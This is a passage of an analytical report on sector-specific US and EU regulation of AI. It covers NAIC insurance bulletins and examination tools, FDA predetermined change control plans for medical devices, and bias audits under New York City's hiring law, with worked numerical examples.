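In traditional insurance law, a price difference is unfair discrimination if differences in expected costs do not justify it. Suppose group A's expected claims are $800 a year per person and group B's are $1,000. An insurer that needs to collect $1.25 for every dollar of claims charges each member of A $1,000 and each member of B $1,250. The 25 percent difference in price is fair under this standard because B's expected claims are also 25 percent higher.

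Equal prices would fail the same test. If the groups are the same size and everyone pays $1,125, the insurer collects the same total, but claims come to 71 percent of A's premiums and 89 percent of B's, so group A is subsidizing group B. A test of group outcomes would give the opposite result, flagging the 25 percent gap and passing the equal prices.

Many states forbid insurers to use race in setting prices, but a neutral variable can stand in for it. Suppose claims still average $800 for each member of group A and $1,000 for each member of group B wherever they live, and that B makes up three quarters of one postal code and one quarter of another. Average claims are then $950 in the first and $850 in the second. An insurer that uses the postal code but not the group will charge everyone in the first area about 12 percent more than people in the second. The average cost there is higher,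 so the surcharge passes the traditional test. But members of A in the first area pay more only because of their neighbors. If the insurer added the group to the model, the effect of the postal code would disappear.

People often call this proxy discrimination. Whether insurance law should forbid it depends on whether "unfair" means unjustified by cost or something broader. The NAIC had to choose wording on this issue in 2020.

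### The 2020 principles

An NAIC working group was then drafting principles on AI, adapted from the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Consumer advocates, notably Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, wanted the NAIC principles to include an instruction for insurers to avoid "proxy discrimination". Trade groups objected that the term had no settled legal meaning and could threaten risk-based pricing. They preferred the established term "unfair discrimination".

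The NAIC adopted the principles in August 2020. Under them, insurers and others using AI should "avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes", but in a way "consistent with the risk-based foundation of insurance". The regulators included the advocates' term, "proxy discrimination", without defining it. They also included the industry's qualifier, which arguably protects the postal code surcharge above because the surcharge reflects a real difference in average cost.

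In 2021 a separate body, the National Council of Insurance Legislators, narrowly defined proxy discrimination for its own model law as intentionally substituting a neutral factor for a factor such as race in order to discriminate. Under this definition, an insurer that used postal codes only because they predicted claims would not be engaging in proxy discrimination.

The timing may instead explain part of the wording. Protests over the killing of George Floyd had drawn unusual attention to race that summer, and the NAIC set up a special committee on race and insurance in July. Without that pressure, the advocates might not have got "proxy" into the text. But the pressure does not explain the qualifier, which came from the older idea that insurance prices should follow risk.

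### The 2023 model bulletin

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on December 4, 2023. A bulletin is an official notice of how a regulator interprets the law and what it expects. States could issue this one without new legislation because it relied on their existing laws, including those on unfair trade practices, claims, corporate governance, rates and market conduct examinations.

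Regulators expect each insurer to have a written program for the responsible use of AI, covering any system that makes or supports a regulated decision. The program should assign responsibility to senior managers who answer to the board. It should also explain how the company lists, documents and tests its systems and monitors them for declining performance. The more serious the possible consequences for customers, the more control regulators expect. Much of this resembles bank guidance on model risk, but it also addresses harm to customers.

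An insurer remains responsible for a system it buys from a vendor. Under the bulletin, insurers should check vendors before hiring them and, where appropriate, obtain contract rights to audit them and require them to cooperate with regulators. Insurers should also test for errors, bias and the potential for unfair discrimination, but the bulletin sets no particular test or pass mark.

The word "bias" caused another argument about vocabulary. Trade groups complained that it was not the legal standard the industry used, according to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text*, but the NAIC kept it. The objection made sense from the industry's point of view, since a statistician might call the $250 price gap between groups A and B bias even though a traditional insurance lawyer would call it accurate pricing.

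By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026) map of adoptions. Twenty-one of the 25 adopted it in 2024, and Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Hawaii followed in 2025. The NAIC does not guarantee that every state kept every element of the model.

Four more states have guidance or regulations of their own:

- Texas issued a bulletin in September 2020 on insurers' use of data from third parties.
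- California issued one in June 2022 on allegations of racial bias and unfair discrimination in marketing, pricing and claims.
- Colorado's first detailed rules under its 2021 insurance law took effect in November 2023, three weeks before the NAIC acted.
- New York issued a circular letter in July 2024, after it had seen the NAIC's text.

New York is the most informative of these because it had the same legal tradition and a ready-made bulletin but chose a more demanding approach. Its regulators expect insurers to check whether AI or outside data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate reason for using it, and then has to look for a less discriminatory way to achieve the same purpose. In the postal code example, the insurer might have to try replacing the code with mileage or traffic data. The NAIC's drafters therefore had an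 alternative to leaving the test open. The map shows neither the bulletin nor state-specific guidance for the remaining 22 states.

### A tool for examiners

Once insurers had written programs, regulators needed a way to inspect them. In summer 2025 the NAIC's working group on big data and AI proposed a set of questionnaires called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, since renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, said its purpose was "to better understand what it is that companies are doing" (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*). States do not have to use it.

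Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) prepared at the end of August, has four parts. In Exhibit A, the company counts its AI systems in each area of business, such as marketing, underwriting and claims. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that could materially affect its finances, and separates generalized linear models, generative or agentic AI, and everything else. Exhibit B covers the written program and comes as either a narrative or a checklist. The company has to explain, for instance, whether the people who test a model are independent of those who built it.

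In Exhibit C, the company gives details of its high-risk models, including their limits, the date of the last test and any official action over their use. The company sets the criteria for high risk, though regulators can ask how it did so. Exhibit D lists 24 types of data for models, from weather and vehicle details to facial analysis, social media, and ethnicity or race, and the company fills in where it gets each one.

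An examiner does not have to use all four exhibits. Suppose a department is looking into an insurer's slow payment of claims. Exhibit A might show that the insurer uses AI only to transcribe phone calls, and the examiner can then go back to the ordinary handbook. If it shows that a model decides which claims to investigate for fraud, the examiner can request Exhibit C and ask how the company tested whether the model singles out some customers unfairly. Exhibit D might show that the model relies on voice analysis from an outside vendor.

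The tool's definition of harm is much narrower than its list of questions. An "Adverse Consumer Outcome" is a decision that hurts the consumer "in a manner that violates" existing insurance standards. In the earlier example, Group B's higher price hurts its members, but it would not be an adverse outcome in a state that applies the traditional cost test. An examiner there could learn in detail how the insurer set the price and still have no basis for objecting to it.

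### The pilot and the industry's objections

Twelve states tested the questionnaires in a pilot scheduled for March to September 2026. They were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Eight of them had adopted the model bulletin and two had their own rules. Florida and Louisiana had neither, so a state could apparently examine insurers' AI without first adopting the bulletin.

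Before the pilot began, trade groups for most kinds of insurers complained in a joint letter of December 5, 2025 that participation was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies. They also objected that the pilot had no fixed length and that regulators could apparently penalize companies for what it revealed (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). They wanted companies to be able to decline, and regulators to use the answers only to improve the tool. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93 percent of the life insurance industry's assets, also asked for a narrower tool. ACLI's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025) proposed removing financial risk, leaving out algorithms that make no autonomous decisions and deleting Exhibit D.

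Regulators made some concessions. They set an end date, and in February their chair, Wisconsin commissioner Nathan Houdek, promised another chance to comment before any final vote. He said the pilot was deliberately broad so states could learn enough to narrow the tool later, according to the NAIC (2026) minutes. The drafters also added a statement that the governance questions create no new requirements.

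Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's advice to insurers, notes that states could compel companies to take part in the pilot and would rely on their examination authority to keep answers confidential. Some regulators assured participants that they would not use the pilot to enforce compliance. The firm still advised clients to treat a request like the early stage of an examination, which seems sensible because the answers could affect what examiners look at next.

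The ACLI wrote again in July 2026, and the next draft shows how much it achieved:

| ACLI's request, July 2026 | Version 5.0, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leave out GLMs and similar transparent models | Regulators kept GLMs and count them separately |
| Delete Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Regulators kept it and let examiners tailor it |
| Drop legal work and services to agents from Exhibit A | Regulators dropped both |
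| Limit "other" operations to those with a consumer or material financial impact | Regulators adopted nearly the same wording |
| Let companies give several states the same answers | Regulators "may accept" answers already given elsewhere |

The industry got definitions changed and categories removed, in one case with a sentence almost identical to its own, but it could not get GLMs excluded, the models that set most car and home insurance prices. The ACLI had argued that GLMs are well understood and already subject to review. It cited the European insurance regulator's view that their risks come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the model's structure. Since the examination covers governance and business practices, that seems a poor argument for excluding GLMs.

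Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the September change as broadening the pilot. It was at least partly a clarification, since the ACLI had already complained in July that the definition of an AI system could cover fixed pricing formulas. Regulators who had earlier stretched a review written for GLMs to cover machine learning were now classifying GLMs as machine learning so that an AI examination would cover them.

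The working group planned to revise the text twice more and to consider version 7.0 for adoption in November. NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), a tentative agenda, scheduled the meeting for November 14 to 17 in Dallas. It is unclear whether members adopted the supplement there.

Some of the pilot states have since gone further on their own. In mid-November, California's department asked insurers for information about their use of AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). On December 4, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported a proposal that would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorized AI actions. Connecticut had adopted the model bulletin in February 2024, but its regulators evidently did not consider it sufficient.

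### Vendors

Examining insurers one at a time is an awkward way to oversee a vendor that sells the same model to many of them. Another NAIC working group is therefore developing a framework that would require suppliers of data and models to register with regulators and face some review. Silverstein reports in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* that in March 2026 the group was considering industry comments that could reduce the number of vendors that would have to register and what they would have to do.

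A registry would fill a gap. At the examination group's meeting in August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, pointed out that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the insurer does nothing. Each insurer knows only about its own dependence on a supplier, so the risk that one faulty update could affect many companies at once may go unnoticed.

### How much can regulators do?

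For several years before the pilot, groups of states had used their examination powers to survey insurers about their AI, with the NAIC coordinating. Of 193 car insurers, 88 percent said they were using, planning to use or exploring AI or machine learning, as did 70 percent of 194 home insurers and 58 percent of 161 life insurers. In a survey published in 2025, 84 percent of 93 health insurers said they were already using it.

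These percentages depend on what companies count as AI, and they measure how common it is, not how well it works. The surveys' main value to regulators was probably practical. They distinguished systems that automate a decision, those that advise a person and those that only supply information, and Exhibit C uses the same three categories. By the time of the pilot, several departments had already demanded such information from insurers and dealt with the answers.

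The pilot added training and frequent contact between states. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation* (2026) scheduled training from February and monthly meetings of the pilot states. By August, Houdek reported that they had been meeting almost weekly. Some states used the questionnaires in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them out separately. They could do either because their insurance departments already had examiners and the legal power to question companies.

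Regulators lacked skills and staff more than legal powers. The trade groups had complained that one tool could not serve both financial and market conduct examinations. Some regulators answered that the two kinds of risk are inseparable, but the drafting group also admitted that it kept a single tool because regulators lacked the resources for two, according to the NAIC (2026) minutes of the December 2025 meeting.

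It is also unclear how much documentation the examiners will find. When Ommen asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing, Imsirovic replied that most of what AM Best heard came from conversations and that it had seen little documentation. Insurers most often answered its questions about governance by saying that a human was in the loop. AM Best had no formal process for collecting such documents, so this is only an impression, but Imsirovic gave it more than two and a half years after the NAIC had told insurers to have a written program.

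### Paperwork or outcomes

Consumer advocates have long objected that this approach measures the wrong thing. An insurer can have a committee, an inventory and a careful policy and still charge one group too much. Birnbaum criticized the bulletin because regulators were asking for descriptions of governance when they could require insurers to test what happens to customers.

Regulators answer that a bulletin cannot create duties the legislature has not enacted, and that the examination tool only helps departments enforce existing law. They also want to know what companies are doing before they decide on stricter rules. Testing outcomes would also be difficult in practice, because most insurers do not record their customers' race and would have to estimate it. Someone would then have to decide how large a difference between racial groups is acceptable and whether to adjust for risk.

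Despite these difficulties, New York and Colorado decided that they could ask for outcome testing. The argument about sequence would also be stronger if the NAIC had committed to a next step. It asked for views on a model law in May 2025 and spent most of an August meeting hearing them, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. The industry opposed the idea, and the working group has since focused on the examination tool.

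But the advocates may underestimate what good examinations can do. Imsirovic told regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice, so examiners should look for cases where a person overruled the system or monitoring led the company to restrict a model. Such evidence is harder to fake than a policy document, though it doesn't test group outcomes.

### Capacity and vocabulary

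Insurance provides stronger evidence of a capacity effect than banking does. Insurance departments surveyed insurers about AI, and then ran the pilot, using powers they had acquired for ordinary examinations. The NAIC's shared reviewers gave technical skill to states that could not afford it. A new AI agency would have had to get the powers from a legislature and the information from companies that were not used to answering it. But every state has this history, so nobody can say how much less a state without it would know.

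The vocabulary effect is also strong, but only for some words. The NAIC took its principles from an international organization and adapted its definition of an AI model from federal sources, but it kept insurance law's definition of harm, including what counts as unfair. This gave the industry an advantage because any text that relied on existing law included the cost test, so the industry did not have to win it again in each negotiation.

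New York and Colorado are the best evidence against a strong claim of path dependence. Their regulators inherited the same cost test as everyone else, and they still moved toward testing outcomes, even though the older test made that change harder to justify.

The template effect is obvious among the states, where the NAIC normally works this way, but there is much less sign of it outside insurance. The carve-out effect began as a request in 2022, when the property insurers' trade association welcomed common principles on AI but asked federal standard-setters for "recognition of the necessary differences in sectoral standards and regulation", in APCIA's *Comments of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association*. Regulators have their own reasons to defend separate rules for insurance. In December 2025, earlier in the week that President Trump signed an order against state AI laws,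 Ommen pointed to a system of state regulation that had "worked for over 150 years". Insurers and their regulators disagree about Exhibit D, but both have something to lose if a general AI law replaces the rules they know.

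## Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before anyone can sell them, whereas bank and insurance regulators mostly examine models that companies already use. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so a program for finding tumors on scans usually needs the FDA's permission. If the maker later retrains the program, the FDA has to decide whether that permission still covers it.

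The FDA's solution is to approve a plan for later changes along with the device. General AI laws in the European Union and Colorado contained a similar idea. Medical devices are therefore a good place to look for a template effect of one field's rules on a general law. Banking and insurance showed little sign of such an effect.

### Clearance by comparison

A device can reach the US market by three main routes. The maker of a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, must get premarket approval by showing that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most other devices that need review take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the third route, De Novo. A device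 authorized that way can serve as a predicate for others.

Two devices are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and the newer one's technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. For example, a company with a new program that flags bleeding on brain scans can compare it with an older program that does the same job, and the FDA's reviewers will mainly want to know whether the new one works about as well.

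A maker needs a new clearance when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule works reasonably well for a hip implant, which a company might redesign every few years, but badly for software that improves with each new batch of data. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI and machine learning (ML), *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to AI/ML-Based Software*, distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which may not. Nearly all the AI devices the agency had authorized were locked, and retraining one would probably have required another review. A maker that knew its program missed bleeds on a new type of scanner therefore had a reason to delay fixing it.

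### From gene tests to a statute

The FDA had already tried approving changes in advance with several gene-sequencing tests that came through the De Novo route. In 2019 it proposed doing the same for AI. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker would describe the changes it intended to make to the algorithm and how it would make them safely.

Manufacturers, trade associations and others submitted over a hundred comments on the proposal. According to JD Supra (2019), they largely urged the FDA to align with groups already developing industry standards. That looks like Gormley's "board room" politics, although the agency also consulted patients at a public meeting in 2020.

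The FDA had warned that it might need more legal authority, and Congress granted it in December 2022 through a short provision in a large spending act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21, § 360e–4*, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot get an inadequate device approved by promising to fix it later. The provision covers all devices that need approval or clearance and does not mention AI.

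The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the most noticeable change was in the title, which now referred to AI in general and not only to machine learning. In August 2024, the FDA had also proposed guidance on plans for devices without AI, as King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes. The FDA had taken an idea from gene tests, applied it to AI, and then proposed it for devices in general.

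In August 2025, the FDA reissued the AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Plans still have the same three parts, and makers can still submit them by any of the three routes. The guidance also covers labeling and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

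The FDA became more cautious about approving changes in advance. In 2019 it was willing to consider plans that would widen a device's intended use, for example from spotting early signs of a disease to helping with a definite diagnosis. It also discussed adding new groups of patients. By 2024 planned changes could improve a device but had to stay within its original intended use, and the FDA considered most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for too difficult to judge in advance.

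### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of the modifications. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker has to state whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every customer will get the same version or, for instance, the program will adapt separately to each hospital's patients. The agency will consider fully automatic updates but regards them as more complicated.

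Next comes the modification protocol, which has four components:

- how the maker will collect data and keep training and test data apart
- how it will retrain the model
- how it will test the result, including the standard the new version has to meet
- how it will release the update, inform users and watch for problems afterward

The last part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. Unlike the impact assessments in general AI laws, this one goes to a regulator that can refuse permission. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may still authorize the device without one.

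If a maker departed from its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes selling it illegal and allows the agency to seek its seizure.

### Retraining a brain-scan program

Suppose a program flags bleeding on CT scans of the head, and the FDA has cleared it for scanners from two manufacturers. The program's developer wants to retrain it for other scanners as hospitals buy them. The developer's description of modifications covers only CT scanners with a stated image quality, used for the same purpose on the same kinds of patients.

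The maker also sets a minimum for sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that the program detects. The maker will test the retrained program on 400 scans with confirmed bleeds from each new scanner, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity has to be above 90 percent.

On scanner C, the program catches 376 of the 400 bleeds, or 94 percent. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400), or about 1.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from 91.7 to 96.3 percent. The program passes, so the maker can update the label, tell its customers and release the new version without asking the FDA again.

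On scanner D, the program catches 368 bleeds, or 92 percent. That is above the floor, but the interval runs from 89.3 to 94.7 percent and so starts below it. The program fails, and the maker cannot release it for that scanner. With the same 92 percent on 1,000 scans, the interval would have started at 90.3 percent and the program would have passed. The plan has to fix the number of scans in advance, because a maker that could keep adding scans until the program passed would sometimes succeed by luck.

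The maker also has to test each scanner separately, because a combined figure can hide poor results on one of them. If the program caught 97 percent of bleeds on 400 scans from familiar machines and only 80 percent on 100 scans from a new one, the combined figure would still be 93.6 percent.

The maker needs a floor for specificity, the share of scans without bleeding that the program does not flag, as well as one for sensitivity, because a program that flags every scan catches every bleed. If specificity falls from 90 to 80 percent, false alarms rise from 100 to 200 per 1,000 scans without bleeding, and radiologists may start ignoring the alarms. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a cancer-imaging system may speed it up as long as neither sensitivity nor specificity drops below a set level.

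The plan would not cover retraining the program to find blood clots as well. In a similar example, the FDA would require a new application before a program that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays could also look for collapsed lungs, even if it were just as accurate at both. The plan would also not cover a change in how the maker confirms which scans really show bleeding, because the FDA had agreed to a minimum performance level measured in a particular way.

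### One clause in three laws

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements, before selling them. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but Article 43(4) exempts changes specified in advance. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar exception. The table compares the US statute with the European Commission's *Article 43* and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*. It uses the 2024 text of Article 43, which EU lawmakers amended in July 2026.

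| | US device statute | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any device that needs approval or clearance | High-risk systems that "continue to learn" after sale or first use | A high-risk system that "continues to learn" after sale or deployment |
| Who fixes the changes | The maker proposes and the FDA approves | "pre-determined by the provider" | "predetermined by the deployer" or its contractor |
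| When | In an application to the FDA | At the initial conformity assessment | At the initial impact assessment |
| Where | In the change control plan | In the technical documentation | In the technical documentation |
| Result | No new application | No "substantial modification" | No "intentional and substantial modification" |

The European and Colorado clauses match closely. Both concern systems that continue to learn, and both oddly list changes to a system's "performance" separately from changes to the system itself. Both then require an initial assessment and technical documentation. They share so much unusual wording that Colorado's clause very likely came from the European one, directly or through another state's bill.

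The American statute shares little with either except the word "predetermined". It also came too late to be the source, since the European Commission had put the clause in its original proposal of April 2021, twenty months before Congress acted. The FDA's 2019 paper was early enough, and it discussed both predetermined changes and algorithms that continue to learn, but the texts show only a resemblance. If every substantial change requires a new assessment, a system that never stops learning would need one constantly. European drafters could have seen this without reading the FDA's paper, and showing that they had used it would require a record of their work.

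The clauses also differ in what they allow. The maker of the brain-scan program retrains it in-house and ships each new version, so the program does not learn after sale in the sense Article 43(4) seems to require. The FDA's plan still covers the new versions. In the EU, the maker would have to rely on the Act's separate definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

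A larger difference is who checks the plan. In the United States, the FDA always checks it. In the EU, an independent body may check it for a product such as a medical device, but providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring. In Colorado, the firm using the system would have done everything itself.

Suppose a Colorado employer had rented a hiring program that learns from managers' choices, and had written in its first impact assessment that the program would adjust the weight it gives to experience. A few months later, the program started to favor younger applicants. Normally, a deliberate change that creates a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination would have required another impact assessment within 90 days. The exception would have removed that requirement because the employer had predicted the change. The employer would still have had to do its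 yearly assessment, but the clause did not require a minimum like the one for the brain-scan program. An employer that rents a program may also have little idea how it will learn.

Colorado replaced the act in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines an intentional and substantial modification as a deliberate change that materially alters the use for which someone designed, sold or set up the system. It drops the exception, though the legislature may not have objected to it, since the new act does not require impact assessments and the exception no longer served a purpose. Developers now have to notify the firms using their systems of updates that are likely to affect the results materially, so lawmakers did have an alternative to specifying changes in advance.

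### What the FDA gained by starting early

The 2019 paper gave the FDA several years of practice before the statute. The agency held a workshop on AI in radiology in 2020 and another on transparency in 2021. It set up a Digital Health Center of Excellence within its device division. The center answered the comments on the paper with a five-action plan, described in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Software as a Medical Device*. The agency has since authorized change plans by all three routes, according to Healthcare Dive.

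The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 by the middle of 2025 and has grown since. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology. The total is a better measure of the agency's workload than of the quality of its reviews, but a reviewer who has examined dozens of programs for reading scans should be better at spotting a weak test. Because so many of the devices are for radiology, the FDA has much less practice with other kinds of AI.

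An agency can lose such experience faster than lawmakers can repeal a statute. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many recently hired FDA employees, including some who reviewed AI devices, and then asked some to come back. The health department soon announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. The department promised to spare device reviewers, but reviewers depend on the people who write policy and organize their work.

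The FDA has meanwhile chosen to review less. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, mainly programs that advise health professionals and let them check the reasons for the advice. Programs that analyze medical images still count as devices. The FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly in 2022 but loosened its approach in January 2026. It now plans not to enforce device requirements for some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense.

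Generative AI falls under the same definition of a device as other software. The FDA consulted a committee of outside advisers about it in November 2024, and about its use in mental health a year later. By the second meeting, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health, although many people were already discussing their problems with general chatbots.

### "Intended use" and general-purpose models

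The FDA could not simply treat those chatbots as devices, because whether a product is a device depends on the use its maker intends. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and tells people not to use it for diagnosis may avoid device law, even if many of them ask it about their symptoms. But a startup that builds the same model into a product for detecting skin cancer is making a device.

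This division of responsibility is partly sensible, because the startup chose the medical use and can test the product for it, while the company behind the model cannot test every possible use. But the public may be less protected against harm from the more widely used product.

Risk categories have the same difficulty. In its 2019 paper, the FDA used an international scheme that sorts medical software by how serious the condition is and how important the software's information is to the decision. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is in the highest of four categories, and software that only informs the care of a minor condition is in the lowest. A chatbot could move from the lowest category to the highest in a single conversation if someone asked about a mild rash and then about chest pain.

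A change plan is also hard to write for a product built on someone else's model. The startup can promise to repeat its tests whenever the model changes, but it cannot describe the change specifically because it does not know what the supplier will do. Insurers have the same problem with their vendors' updates. The startup could keep using an old version if the supplier continues to offer it, but it would then lose much of the benefit of a change plan.

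### Do old standards carry forward?

The best argument for the device approach is that someone outside the company sees the test and the pass mark before the change happens. The maker of the brain-scan program therefore cannot lower the pass mark after a disappointing result. Neither the bank guidance nor the insurance bulletin required anything as definite. The maker also benefits because it can release a good update as soon as the tests are complete.

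However, most of these plans accompany devices that the FDA clears by comparing them with existing ones, and critics have long argued that this preserves old standards. A new device may be equivalent to one from 2015, which was equivalent to one from 2005, and so on back to one that nobody tested thoroughly. Many of the earliest devices in these chains were on sale before the device law of 1976, and the government had never systematically reviewed their safety. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) process for this reason, though it did not conclude that the devices on the market were unsafe.

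Studies of recalls support both sides. The law professor Ralph Hall studied the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that fewer than 0.5 percent of the 510(k) submissions in his study had led to one. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 that devices whose predicates had had such a recall were over six times as likely to have one themselves. The findings are compatible, because six times a very small risk can still be small. Kadakia's result is more relevant to whether faults carry forward, though it does not prove that the comparison with a predicate caused them.

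Recalls are also a poor measure for AI. A broken pump is obvious, but if a program misses a few more bleeds than it should, each hospital sees only a handful of cases and may blame chance. Another 2023 study, by Urs Muehlematter and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that the makers of more than a third of the cleared AI devices had used a predicate without AI. Such a comparison may show whether the new device is accurate enough, but it provides no guidance on problems such as biased training data.

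Congress partly anticipated this problem in the 2022 statute. A competitor may compare its device only with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not with one the maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise, a series of changes that the FDA never examined individually could become the new standard. But the rule can keep the standard low. If the brain-scan program had a sensitivity of 93 percent when the FDA cleared it and reaches 97 percent after three updates, a competitor still needs to match only the 93 percent version until the maker gets the improved version cleared in a later application. The maker may have no reason to do that.

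### How far the device rules reached

The clearest template effect is within device regulation. The FDA proposed the "predetermined change control plan" in 2019, and Congress used the same unusual phrase for the same thing in 2022. The EU may have taken the idea from the FDA, and Colorado very likely took it from the EU. If both did, an American agency's idea reached an American state through the EU and lasted there for two years, which is some influence but not path dependence.

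There is better evidence in Europe that device rules influenced the wording of later AI rules, though the influence came from the EU's own device law. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider states in its instructions and sales materials, in terms close to those of the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. Lawmakers later had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. The influence also ran the other way when the FDA took the definition of AI in its 2024 guidance from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

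The capacity effect is real, since the FDA had already held workshops, set up a specialized center and reviewed companies' plans when it wrote the final guidance. But it had been reviewing devices since the 1970s and would have received applications for devices that use AI even without the 2019 paper. The early start probably gained it a few years.

Device makers also got a carve-out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where it finds that product law already protects people equally well. Colorado's 2026 act requires no such finding and exempts devices under FDA oversight.

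## Hiring and school rules: what other states copied

American employers can use hiring software without getting approval first, unlike companies that want to sell medical devices. Civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate, but enforcement usually depends on a rejected applicant suspecting discrimination and complaining. The first AI hiring rules, in Illinois and New York City, aimed to make the tools more visible. Researchers have since compared the wording of well over a thousand AI bills, so the evidence about copying is more systematic here than in banking, insurance or medicine.

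### Two early laws

Illinois legislators unanimously passed their law on video interviews in 2019. Before using AI to analyze a recorded interview, an employer must tell the applicant, explain in general terms how the AI works and what it looks at, and get the applicant's consent. The employer must also delete the video within 30 days of an applicant's request. In 2021 the legislature added a requirement that employers that let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview report figures on applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The law specifies no penalty for violations.

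*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) traces New York City's Local Law 144 to a troubled effort to open up the city government's own algorithms. In 2020 council member Laurie Cumbo proposed requiring private employers to disclose and audit their hiring tools, and the council passed the bill in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection went through two rounds of public comment and two delays before the law took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must now get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it on their websites, and notify applicants that they use the tool.

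The city has no power over software companies based elsewhere, so it put the duties on employers. Most employers rent their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the code or training data.

### The arithmetic of a bias audit

A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, the second group's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and can keep using the tool, though the published ratio may be useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue under other laws.

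Some tools only score applicants and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, it has selected 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

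Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated the possible effect in *Auditing the Audits*. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, *x* other applicants might have given no information. In the extreme case where all *x* belong to that group, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). With 30 selected out of 100 and 50 unknown, the rate could be from 20 to 53 percent. If the most successful group's rate is 35 percent, the published impact ratio is 0.86, but the true ratio could be between 0.57 and 1.52.

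Under that assumption, 70 percent of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues could test might really have been below 0.8. The unknown applicants surely come from several groups, as the researchers acknowledge. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28 percent.

### Who complied

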